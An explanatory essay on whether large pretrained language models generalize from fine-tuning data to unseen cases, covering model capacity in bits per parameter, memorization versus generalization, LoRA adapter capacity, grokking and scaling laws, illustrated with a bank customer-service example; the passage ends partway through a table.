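# Whether large pretrained models can extend fine-tuning to unseen cases, and where their capacity to learn runs out

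## What the claim says and what counts as an unseen case

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers first train it at length on a very large body of general text, then more briefly on examples chosen to fit it to a particular use. Those examples never cover every case the model will be given, so how far people can rely on it depends on how it handles the cases they leave out.

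Suppose a bank collects 4,000 customer questions about balances, lost cards, transfers and account closures, has its staff write a good answer to each, and trains a model on the pairs. A month later, a customer writes that her father has died and asks how to close his account. None of the 4,000 questions mentions a death. Real systems often receive such questions. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019) contains queries of 150 kinds plus others that fit none of them, and treats such out-of-scope queries as inevitable because most users do not know exactly what a system covers.

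One common answer is that a large enough model can learn the pattern behind the 4,000 answers, so it will also handle question 4,001. Researchers build methods on this expectation. *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, trains a model to produce results that exceed a stated threshold, and relies on the model to extrapolate to better results than its training examples contain.

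The claim has three steps, and each can fail while the others hold:

1. The model has room to fit the data. Some setting of its adjustable numbers reproduces the training answers, and training finds it.
2. What training finds is a pattern behind the answers, and not only the answers.
3. That pattern gives the right answer in the new case.

A model without enough capacity would still get some of the bank's 4,000 questions wrong after training. A model that had enough capacity and only memorized the answers would get those questions right but have trouble with a lost-card report in unfamiliar words. The failure at the last step is harder to spot. Suppose every answer about closing an account ends by saying that the account holder must sign a form. A model that learns to say this has found a real pattern that holds for every customer in the data, but it will also tell the daughter to get her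 father's signature.

### How training works

A model consists of a fixed procedure for turning text into predictions and a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) cites a model with 8 billion parameters that learned from 15 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

The loss measures how bad the model's predictions are. For text, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50 percent and 4.6 if it was 1 percent. Training computes the loss on a batch of examples, works out which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, moves every parameter a little in that direction, and repeats.

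Pretraining does this on general text and produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but hasn't been trained specifically to answer a bank's customers. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's parameters and continues training on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the data as examples of correct responses to prompts. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely. *Too Big to Think* (2025) gives the usual order as pretraining, then SFT, then RL.

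To test whether the model has learned more than its examples, the bank could train it on 3,600 pairs and hold out the other 400 for testing. Researchers call correct performance on cases outside the training data generalization, and they contrast it with memorization, which means storing particular examples. A single right answer does not show which of the two produced it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that saw the 31-digit value of 2 to the power 100 in training. If it later gives the right digits, it may have stored them or done the multiplication.

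A good score on the 400 held-out pairs shows that the model did more than memorize its training pairs. It gives very little evidence about how the model will handle the daughter's case, because those 400 came from the same set as the other 3,600, and no one in that set has died. The classical mathematical guarantees of generalization have the same gap. According to *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026), they all assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, meaning the same source with the same mix of cases.

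### Three senses of capacity

"Enough capacity" can mean at least three things.

Capacity can mean what the model is able to represent. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) define representational capacity as the set of hypotheses, or input-output rules, that a model can express with some value of its parameters. A polynomial with powers up to 15 can trace every straight line and many curves, so it has more of this capacity than a straight line. Under this definition, a model may be able to represent a rule even if no training run would ever find the parameter values that express it.

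Capacity can also mean storage, measured in bits. Morris and colleagues define a model's capacity as the most information it can store about any possible training dataset, and estimate it at about 3.6 bits per parameter for one family of models.

The remaining sense is what training can make the model learn. Arpit and colleagues call this effective capacity, and they attach it to a learning algorithm 𝒜, which is the model together with its training procedure:

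EC(𝒜) = { h : there is a dataset D such that h ∈ 𝒜(D) }

Effective capacity is the set of all rules h that the training procedure could arrive at from some dataset. Training the same network for longer can increase its effective capacity. Other writers use the term more loosely. *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026), a physics paper, uses it for the practical ability to capture the important features of the available data, given that the data are noisy and limited in number.

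Because the formal definition refers only to "some dataset", a rule covering bereaved relatives is reachable from some training set, but not necessarily from the bank's 4,000 pairs. Arpit and colleagues themselves doubt that any notion of effective capacity that ignores the data can explain why networks generalize.

Spare capacity also doesn't ensure that a model learns the pattern rather than memorizing the examples. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that a model with more parameters than training examples could in principle memorize them all by giving each its own parameter. *LLM-Inspired Pretrain-Then-Finetune for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (2026) comes closest to proving the claim, but its result is conditional. It proves, for its own setting, that greater capacity typically reduces the error caused by a model being too simple for its problem.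 But a model needs enough data to use that capacity, and without pretraining, a larger model can do worse on new cases after fine-tuning. Pretraining on plentiful data reduces this trade-off.

### A scale of unseen cases

An unseen case can be anything from another lost card to a job that nobody at the bank had in mind. The table orders these cases roughly by how much has changed.

| What is new | In the fine-tuning data | The unseen case |
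|---|---|---|
| An input of a familiar kind | Lost-card reports | Another customer's lost-card report |
| The wording of the instruction | "Answer this customer" | "Draft what the help desk should send back" |
| The task | Answering complaints | Summarizing a week of complaints for a manager |
| The rule | Closing an account takes 30 days' notice | The bank now asks for 14 days |
| The length or combination of steps | The fee on one transfer; one currency conversion | The total cost of five transfers in three currencies |
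| The kind of situation | Answering questions in a chat | Working through accounts with software tools and coming across a fraud |

For decades, researchers focused almost entirely on the top row. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers on how language programs generalize and describe a long period in which researchers asked only that test data differ from training data, which a random split guarantees. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, calls this local generalization. An example is a program that learns from many labelled photographs of cats and dogs and then sorts new ones. His example of broad generalization would be a household robot that can enter a kitchen it has never seen and make coffee. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything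 encountered before.

The changed rule fits awkwardly on the scale because it changes which answer is right for a given input. If x is the input and y is the right answer, the training data reflect both p(x), how often each input occurs, and p(y|x), which answer goes with it. A reworded instruction changes p(x) but not p(y|x), so the right answer stays the same and the model's output can be checked against it. A new rule changes p(y|x). Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. They observe that if the same input has one answer in training and the opposite answer in the test, it is unclear what would count as generalizing well. The usual solution is to put the missing information into the input, by naming the product or stating the new notice period. A fair test of a changed rule therefore measures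 whether the model applies a rule it can read when its training examples taught it a different one.

Mathematics supplies cleaner examples of longer problems and new combinations. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, pair training problems with test problems built to differ in one respect. For added length, the model trains on counting the rectangles that fit inside a regular octagon along its sides and diagonals, and the test asks for the same count in a twelve-sided figure. For a combination, it trains separately on the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and on the roots of polynomials; the test asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. (It is x² + 1.)

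A third pair of their problems is harder. In training, the model counts five-letter words made from a limited supply of letters by going through the cases one at a time. The test asks for the number of words of length n made from three letters, each available n − 1 times. Going through cases is now unworkable, so the method the model practised gets in its way. A short solution is to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use only one letter.

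An unseen case can be a new kind of situation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trained a model on chat transcripts in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. It then tested the model in situations where it was acting on its own with software tools and faced a dilemma itself.

A case missing from the fine-tuning data may still have appeared in pretraining. The bank's 4,000 pairs contain no deaths, but the general text used in pretraining surely contains many letters about the accounts of dead relatives. Chollet separates situations that are new to the system from those that are also new to its developer. Only the second kind rules out the possibility that the system succeeds because its developer anticipated the situation. Even newness to the system is hard to establish for large models. Hupkes and colleagues point out that these models' training data are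 often not public, so an outsider often cannot tell whether a supposedly novel test item was in the data.

### Why no training set fixes its own extension

Most people asked for the next number after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 will say 32, since each number is double the one before. But these are also the largest numbers of regions that can be made inside a circle by placing one to five points on its edge and joining every pair with a straight line. Six points give 31 regions. The formula for n points is n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 + n(n−1)/2 + 1, which gives 256 for the tenth term, while doubling gives 512. Both rules fit the first five numbers exactly, so a learner that can already represent both gains nothing from more capacity when choosing between them.

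*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) counts the rules that fit a given set of examples. If there are n possible inputs and k possible answers, and the learner has seen m of the inputs, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ different rules fit the examples. For any unseen input, each of the k answers is given by the same number of those rules. In the paper's worked case, the inputs and answers both run from 0 to 18, and the learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion rules fit these examples. One is "the answer equals the input", which gives 0 for the input 0. Another is x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), in arithmetic that wraps round at 19, which gives 9. A learner with no preference among the rules has a 1 in 19 chance of being right on an unseen input, the same as before it saw any data.

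Results of this type are called no-free-lunch theorems. The natural objection is that they give equal weight to every conceivable rule, when almost all conceivable rules are noise. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls that assumption absurd for the real world. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems disproportionately produce data with short descriptions, and that neural networks are biased towards short descriptions too. If so, this match is why learning works as often as it does.

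A model can have a preference of this sort and still have enormous capacity. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) illustrates this with a high-degree polynomial whose loss includes a penalty on the coefficients that grows steeply with the power of x. When the data points lie on a straight line, countless settings of the coefficients fit them perfectly, and training settles on the line because it has the lowest penalty. The higher powers remain available for data that require them. This seems a good answer to the worry that a big model must memorize, and so it supports the idea that a model can learn a general pattern from examples.

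A preference for simple rules helps much less in getting from a pattern to a new case. It gives 32 even when the numbers came from the circle, and it also gives "the account holder signs the form". Ebtekar and colleagues add that there is no single fixed measure of simplicity. A preference for low powers of x works well for "the answer equals the input" but very badly for "round down to the nearest ten", which is just as easy to state. A learner also can't justify its preference purely from past successes, because past problems are another set of examples, and the same count applies to the next problem.

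So the claim depends on an assumption that capacity does not guarantee. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's version of it: a hypothesis that fits a large enough set of training examples will also fit unobserved cases. Whether this is true depends on both the world and the learner, and it holds for some extensions but not others. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that models with equally strong held-out scores can behave very differently in use, so a high score does not prove the assumption either. Telling two rules apart requires information about a case where they give different results. For the number sequence, that means a sixth term or a mention of circles. For the bank, it could be one training example about an estate, a sentence on estates in the model's instructions,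 or enough letters from executors in the pretraining text to make the model unlikely to ask for the father's signature.

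## How much a model can store

A model can fit its fine-tuning examples only if it has enough capacity. Researchers have known for about a decade that neural networks usually have far more capacity than their training data require. The best-known experiment on this used data with no pattern to learn.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with a random one. Ordinary image networks still learned these labels with no change to their training settings. A version of the Inception design with about 1.65 million parameters got every random label in the training set right, but scored 9.78 percent on the test set, about what guessing would give. When trained on the true labels, the same network again scored 100 percent on the training set, and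 between 86 and 89 percent on the test set. On ImageNet, with about a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95.2 percent of the random labels.

In the experiment, networks fit random labels with low training error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this counts against a common explanation for generalization, that a network can express only fairly simple rules. A network limited in that way would have failed to fit random labels. The same networks did well on the true labels, so the experiment doesn't show that networks can't generalize. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes more narrowly that a network's design cannot by itself explain why it generalizes, and that an explanation also has to draw on factors such as the structure of the data or the biases of the training algorithm.

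Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure in bits that separates the two outcomes. It treats the loss on an answer as the cost of encoding it, which is −log₂ p bits if the model gave that answer a probability p. Their measure is

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

The sum is the number of bits needed to encode the n training answers, each using the model's predictions just before it trains on that answer. The last term is the number of bits needed to encode n new answers using the finished model's predictions. If the answers are coin flips, each takes one bit before training and new flips still take one bit each afterward, so the difference is close to zero however many flips the model has memorized. If the answers follow a yes-or-no rule that the model learns after 50 examples, the difference is roughly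 50 bits.

### Counting stored bits

To measure how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues had to separate memorization from generalization. They again use encoding length, but compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of this kind of data. If a sentence takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the trained one, the trained model has memorized 50 bits about that sentence. Any reduction in length that the reference model also achieves counts as generalization.

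For ordinary text, estimates of how much a model has stored depend on the choice of reference model. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by using random data. They built sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token independently and uniformly from a list of 2,048, so each token carries exactly 11 bits and each sequence 704. No sequence contains information about another, so the model has nothing to generalize from, and any reduction in the bits needed to encode the data must come from memorization.

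They trained small GPT-type models from scratch on increasingly large sets of these sequences, for a million steps each, and added up the stored bits. The total rose with the amount of data and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, the amount contained in 35,700 sequences. The average over all models was 3.51 bits per parameter, and a line fitted through the results gave 3.64, hence the usual figure of about 3.6. Using 32 bits instead of 16 to represent each parameter raised the average only to 3.83.

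The paper covers models from 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but the capacity figure comes from models with at most 20 million. The two largest, with about 125 million and 1.5 billion, were used to test a separate prediction about how well an outsider can tell whether a given text was in the training data. Applying 3.6 bits per parameter to a model with billions of parameters is therefore an extrapolation. The figure is also a lower bound, because training may not find the parameter values that store the most.

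Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with deduplicated text from the web. The models memorized small datasets. Once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorized fewer bits and began to predict new text better. The first version of the paper called this change grokking, a term for a delayed jump in performance on unseen cases, but the abstract of the 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, omits the word. The researchers also tested whether the models could continue a passage exactly from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on very small datasets could do this for every training passage. Models trained on very large ones continued unseen passages exactly about as often as training passages, so an exact continuation no longer indicated memorization.

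Between the two regimes, the test loss followed a curve known as double descent. Error on new cases usually falls at first, rises near the point where the model can only just fit its data, and then falls again. Morris and colleagues could locate the turning point because they knew both the size of the data and the model's capacity in bits. Test loss rose as the data approached the model's capacity and fell quickly once the data exceeded it. One theory they offer is that a model without room for each example has to share information between examples, and this shared information carries over to new ones. That would push a model toward learning patterns, but only once its capacity is full.

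### Why facts take up more room

A lower figure, about 2 bits per parameter, is also in common use. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) arrived at it in *Physics of Language Models* by training models on invented biographies. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, all chosen at random from fixed lists, and a city of work determined by the employer. These entries come to about 47 bits per person. After enough training, models of many sizes and designs stored such facts at about this rate. The researchers estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

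The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter is probably mainly due to the two teams counting different things. Morris and colleagues counted every bit that helped a model reproduce an exact sequence. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, which appeared in many different wordings during training and which their models could give in answer to a question. Their count leaves out the capacity used to learn how the sentences are worded.

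Capacity also depends on the amount of training. A model stored 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. In the experiment on random sequences, a dataset just large enough to fill the 6.86-million-parameter model would have gone through training more than 57,000 times. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 with 100 exposures per fact. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address shows that a page comes from Wikipedia, reduced the drop to a factor of 2. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter for its own family of small models.

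In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) doubt that a fixed number of bits per parameter is the right way to describe capacity. They looked for the narrowest one-layer network that could memorize a given set of random facts perfectly, where width is the number of values the network uses to represent each token. They tuned the training settings carefully and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact. Over sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so each fixed addition to the width multiplied the number of facts the network could hold. They attribute the less favourable results of earlier studies to short training and limited tuning.

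Their parameter count leaves out the table that holds one row of numbers for every name in the data, and this table grew with the number of facts. A parameter stored in 16 bits also can't hold more than 16 bits of information. So storage is still limited, but the result suggests that 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter are low estimates.

### Ten thousand examples in a billion parameters

Even by the low estimates, a model can store far more than a typical fine-tuning set contains. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters can hold about 3.6 billion bits. A fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, each 200 tokens long, has 2 million tokens. If each token carries 2 bits, storing the set word for word takes 4 million bits, about 0.1 percent of the model's capacity. At Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter, the share is 0.2 percent.

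The assumption of 2 bits per token is on the high side. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the loss on language-model datasets is usually around 1 bit per token, and the total loss over a first pass through the data is an upper limit on the bits needed to memorize it. The 4,000 examples from the bank discussed earlier would fill only 0.6 percent of the model even if they were random tokens of 11 bits each. Filling the model at 2 bits per token would take 9 million examples.

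Fine-tuning therefore rarely fills a large model's memory to the point where it has to find the pattern, and this is even less likely in a larger model. But a model can generalize without running out of room, as Wilson's polynomial did with its higher powers unused. The labels of CIFAR10's 50,000 training photographs come to about 166,000 bits, and at 3.6 bits per parameter, Zhang's Inception network could store nearly 6 million bits. The network therefore seems to have been less than 3 percent full when it classified up to 89 percent of new photographs correctly, though this is a rough estimate because the 3.6-bit rate comes from a different kind of network.

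### Parameters already in use

This calculation assumes the billion parameters are empty, but pretraining has already stored information in them. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters, which by their estimate could hold about 29 billion bits. Its 15 trillion training tokens, at 1 bit each, contain about 500 times as much.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained models of 6 million parameters and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a penalty for any change in their predictions on earlier text. A model that had seen only 20 tokens per parameter in pretraining improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. A model that had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less.

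With a weak penalty, even the heavily trained small models reached the target loss on Spanish, but with severe forgetting. A full model can therefore still take in new examples by overwriting old material. The lack of room damages the model's earlier knowledge and does not necessarily push it towards a pattern in the new data. The damage may be slight for small fine-tuning sets. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, on roughly 200,000 examples of a hardware description language. With the penalty in place, its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell.

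### How much a LoRA adapter holds

Much fine-tuning leaves the original parameters untouched. In LoRA, a developer freezes the model and trains only small added matrices, known together as an adapter. A frozen matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to it, and a setting called the rank determines how thin they are. At rank 16, the two together contain 131,072 trainable numbers.

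Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much LoRA adapters can store, using the same random sequences as Morris and colleagues. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Adapters of equal size stored 1.5 times as much on the transformer's MLP layers, which process each place in the text separately, as on its attention layers, which combine information from different places.

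Pretraining does not increase how much arbitrary data an adapter can store. In the researchers' first test, an adapter stored 2.80 bits per parameter when attached to a pretrained model, but only 0.71 when attached to a model with random parameters. The random model could never give any token a probability much above 2 percent, which limited how much the adapter could store. Once the researchers let training adjust a single number that scales the model's output, the adapter on the random model stored 3.23 bits per parameter.

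Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter with about 40 million trainable parameters, attached to a 7-billion-parameter model, can hold about 80 million bits. That is 20 times what the 10,000 examples need. A rank-1 adapter on a half-billion-parameter model held only about 1.2 million bits after their standard training run, so the examples would not fit in it.

Evidence from Thinking Machines Lab suggests that such a tight adapter is not forced to learn the pattern. Its researchers trained adapters of different ranks for a single pass over large instruction datasets. Low-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank. In a single pass, nearly every example is new to the model, so the low-rank adapters were falling behind in learning what the examples have in common. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, likewise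 reports that such capacity limits predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning.

Storing most of a text is also different from being able to recite it. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, trained adapters on two models of 8 billion parameters to memorize long passages and lists of phone numbers. They found that the drop in loss, ΔL, follows a power law in the rank r and the length ℓ of the text:

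ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b

C, α and β are positive constants fitted for each model and type of data. The drop is larger at higher rank and smaller for longer texts. The law accounts for at least 98 percent of the variation in every setting tested, excluding texts that were already close to memorized.

Yet some adapters with an average loss near zero got almost none of the text right. When a model always writes its most probable token, a probability above 50 percent guarantees that it writes the right one. Below that, another token can be more probable, and one wrong token changes the context for everything after it. In one experiment, 28 percent of all first errors occurred at the same position in the text. Xu and colleagues then focused training on tokens still below 50 percent. At rank 64, this raised an adapted Llama model's exact recall of phone numbers from 59 to 100 percent.

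### What fine-tuning actually stores

These experiments make models store as much as they can. Ordinary fine-tuning usually teaches a task, and Tan and colleagues measured how much of its capacity a model uses in that case. They trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 additions of three-digit numbers, which the base model already got right 77 percent of the time. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy on held-out additions to between 93.5 and 96 percent. The adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, or about a tenth of a bit per example, though it had capacity for millions of bits. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, accuracy reached 94 percent and the adapter stored about 57 bits.

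The same type of adapter memorized readily when there was no rule to find. In another task, the training data contained random codes, such as a two-digit number assigned to one invented user. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 percent of the bits in these short codes. GRPO stored none, because the model almost never produced the right code by chance and so got almost no reward to learn from. The addition problems are a favourable case, since the model could mostly do them already, but they are good evidence against the idea that a model with spare capacity will use it to memorize its training examples.

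Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned models on a million 128-token sequences of real text, in one pass. They then tested whether the models, given 50 tokens of a sequence, would produce the next 50 exactly, leaving out sequences that the base model could already complete. At 2 bits per token, the whole dataset would fill only about 5 percent of the capacity of their 1.4-billion-parameter model. That model memorized 0.015 percent of the sequences from general web pages and 4.6 percent of those from a collection of company emails. Although the test misses anything the model stored but could not recite exactly, lack of capacity clearly did not limit memorization here.

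Which sequences a model memorizes is fairly predictable. Borkar and colleagues measured how unlikely each sequence was under the base model and how far one training step on it lowered the loss. Using these measurements, a classifier trained on one earlier fine-tuning run usually ranked a memorized sequence above one that was not memorized. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it did so at least 90 percent of the time on all six types of text. Memorized sequences also tended to share more phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data. In another model, removing the tenth of the data that the classifier ranked highest cut memorization of computer code from 3.7 to 1.9 percent and changed accuracy on general tests by at most 1.7 percentage points. Removing a random tenth made almost no difference.

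Larger models memorized more. Across five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size multiplied the memorization rate by about 2.5 for chats, 2.7 for code and 6.8 for web pages. The first two figures are uncertain with only five sizes, but memorization grew more slowly than the number of parameters for all three types of data. The largest model memorized 93 to 95 percent of the sequences that the smallest one did, and many others. A developer can therefore fine-tune a small model first to find out what a large one is likely to repeat. A classifier built from the smallest model ranked the largest model's memorized web pages correctly 97 percent of the time, but only 73 percent of the time for chats, the kind of data a bank would use.

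## What a larger model learns that a smaller one does not

Larger models learn things that smaller ones miss, even though a small model usually has room to store its fine-tuning examples. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that much of the difference is in the less common parts of the training data, which a small model can fail to learn no matter how long it trains.

### A rule and its exceptions

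Many tasks require learning both a rule and its exceptions. English verbs mostly take "-ed" in the past tense, but "go" becomes "went". The bank's transfer fees might follow one price list, except for a few business customers who negotiated their own rates. A model that answers questions about these fees has to apply the price list to new customers and remember which customers have different rates.

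Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, reduce this situation to a problem they can solve mathematically. Each input x is a list of d random numbers. A hidden list of weights w defines the rule, under which the right answer is +1 if the weighted sum w·x is positive and −1 if it is negative. In the training data, a fraction 1 − ε of the examples are labeled with the rule's answer. The remaining fraction ε are labeled by coin flip, and nothing marks them as exceptions. The model's memorization error is the share of coin-flip examples it gets wrong when it sees them again, and its generalization error is the share of new inputs on which its answer differs from the rule's.

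The coin flips here stand for facts, so ignoring them counts as failure, although statisticians would normally treat them as noise the model should ignore.

A linear model, which can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, cannot do well on both scores. Even if it found the hidden weights exactly, it would get half of the exceptions wrong. Developers can adjust how closely it fits every example through regularization, a penalty on large weights. With almost no penalty, it recalls as many exceptions as it can, and with a moderate one it follows the rule better, but no setting does well on both.

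Spare capacity changes this. Farné and colleagues gave the model a practically unlimited number of additional features, each a fixed nonlinear function of the input. Its performance then depends on two numbers: μ₁, the strength of the linear part of these features, which can express the rule, and μ⋆, the strength of the nonlinear part, which can store exceptions. If μ⋆ is above zero and the penalty is close to zero, the model recalls every exception. When training minimizes the squared error, one ratio also gives the best generalization that any model of this type can reach:

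μ₁/μ⋆ = 1 / √( π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1 )

The best ratio of the linear part to the nonlinear part is about 1.03 when a tenth of the examples are exceptions and 0.83 when a fifth are, so a model needs a stronger nonlinear part when there are more exceptions. Above this ratio, the model needs some penalty to follow the rule as well as possible, and the penalty makes it forget exceptions. Below it, the model memorizes all the exceptions but learns the rule less well. A model with spare capacity can learn the rule and memorize the exceptions, but how well it does both depends on how its features divide that capacity.

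When a tenth of the examples are exceptions to the rule and there are about 2.2 examples per input dimension, a model at the best ratio gets 20.8 percent of new cases wrong, compared with 20.1 percent for the best possible predictor of the rule. This small difference grows with more data. The model eventually needs four times as many examples to halve its error, while the best possible predictor needs only twice as many.

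Ordinary neural networks learn their features rather than starting with fixed ones, and this seems to help a great deal. Farné and colleagues trained image networks to tell cats from dogs, with 1,228 randomly labelled cars among the 6,144 training photographs. They then froze each network and refitted only its last layer under different penalties. With random, untrained features, the last layer that was best at telling cats from dogs failed to reproduce the assigned labels for many of the cars. With the features of a trained four-layer network, the best last layer still gave the assigned label for every car. A trained two-layer network fell in between, although it had about as many parameters as the four-layer one, so parameter count alone doesn't explain the result. The exceptions were also all cars, which probably made them easier to separate from the cat-dog rule than a few mislabelled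 cats would have been.

### When a model memorizes before it generalizes

A model can memorize its training examples first and learn a rule only later, which is called delayed generalization, or grokking. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* investigates how grokking depends on model size. Its small transformers learned division modulo a prime p, where numbers wrap round at p. For example, 3 divided by 5 is 2 modulo 7, because 5 times 2 is 10, which wraps round to 3. Each model trained on half of the possible problems and was tested on the other half.

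Some models with well over the capacity needed to memorize all the training answers generalized straight away, without memorizing first. The paper explains this by how fast a model generalizes and how fast it memorizes. The generalizing time is the number of passes through the data a model needs to reach 99 percent on the held-out problems. The memorizing time is the number it needs to reach 99 percent on random answers containing the same amount of information.

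Memorizing time depends almost entirely on how much of the model the data would fill, which the paper calls the capacity fraction:

f = K / (C · P)

According to the fit, a model memorizes its training data in 12.07 · e^(11.1f) passes, where f = K/(P · C) is the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill. K is the number of bits the training answers would contain if they were random, P is the number of parameters, and C is the capacity measured for these models, 0.78 bits per parameter. For p = 113, K is about 43,300 bits, enough to fill a model with 55,000 parameters. Memorizing takes about 37 passes if the data would fill a tenth of the model's capacity, and about 3,100 if they would fill half.

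Larger models need fewer passes through the training data both to memorize the answers and to generalize, but as size increases, the memorizing time at first falls much more steeply. The smallest models learn neither the training answers nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones find the rule before they can memorize the answers, so their training and test scores rise together. Beyond a certain size, models memorize the answers first and generalize later.

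For ten primes from 97 to 139, the paper compared the model size at which the two times crossed with the size at which grokking became consistent. The two sizes ranked the primes in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.988. However, grokking typically began at a size about 32 percent below the crossing, and this gap changed with the training settings. The two sizes are also not fully independent measurements, because the generalizing time and the grokking delay both come from the same test curves. The paper then extrapolated the fitted formulas to predict that no model of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. This was roughly right. Five models trained on primes between 173 and 191 did grok consistently, but none of those tested at 193, 197 or 199 did.

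The larger models memorized the training answers first but still learned the rule. A high training score is therefore weaker evidence that a larger model has learned it. If a developer stopped training as soon as the answers were right, a medium-sized model would have learned the rule, but a large one might not have.

### What a small model leaves out

Modular division is a single task, whereas a language model learns thousands of tasks from one mixture of text. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that a small model will miss part of such a mixture even with unlimited training. They start from a formula that describes the loss of many language models fairly well:

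L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. A and B are constants, and Huang and colleagues take α to be about 0.46 and β about 0.51. With unlimited data, the B/D^β term disappears but A/N^α remains, so a model's size sets a floor on its loss. A larger model can get below that floor with limited data. With these exponents, it needs to be only about four times as large, if its developer divides the computing budget optimally between size and data.

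With enough data, a small model can match a larger model's loss, but only if the small model's floor, the loss it would approach with unlimited data, is lower than the larger model's loss. This argument assumes that the formula holds for unlimited data, which nobody can check, and Huang and colleagues present it only as a reason to look further. It also doesn't show what the small model is missing.

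The paper analyses a network that learns several prediction tasks at once. All the tasks share one layer of N units, and each task depends on its own set of features. A feature's strength is how much the task's error falls when the shared layer represents it. If task k makes up a fraction πₖ of the data and its j-th feature has strength λₖⱼ, leaving that feature out adds πₖ · λₖⱼ to the average loss. The best network of width N therefore keeps the N features with the highest πₖ · λₖⱼ, which the paper calls utility.

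Suppose there are two tasks, one making up 95 percent of the data and the other 5 percent. Each has five features, with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25.

| Place | Feature | Frequency × strength | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, feature 1 | 0.95 × 1 | 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, feature 2 | 0.95 × 1/4 | 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, feature 3 | 0.95 × 1/9 | 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, feature 4 | 0.95 × 1/16 | 0.059 |
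| 5 | Rare task, feature 1 | 0.05 × 1 | 0.050 |
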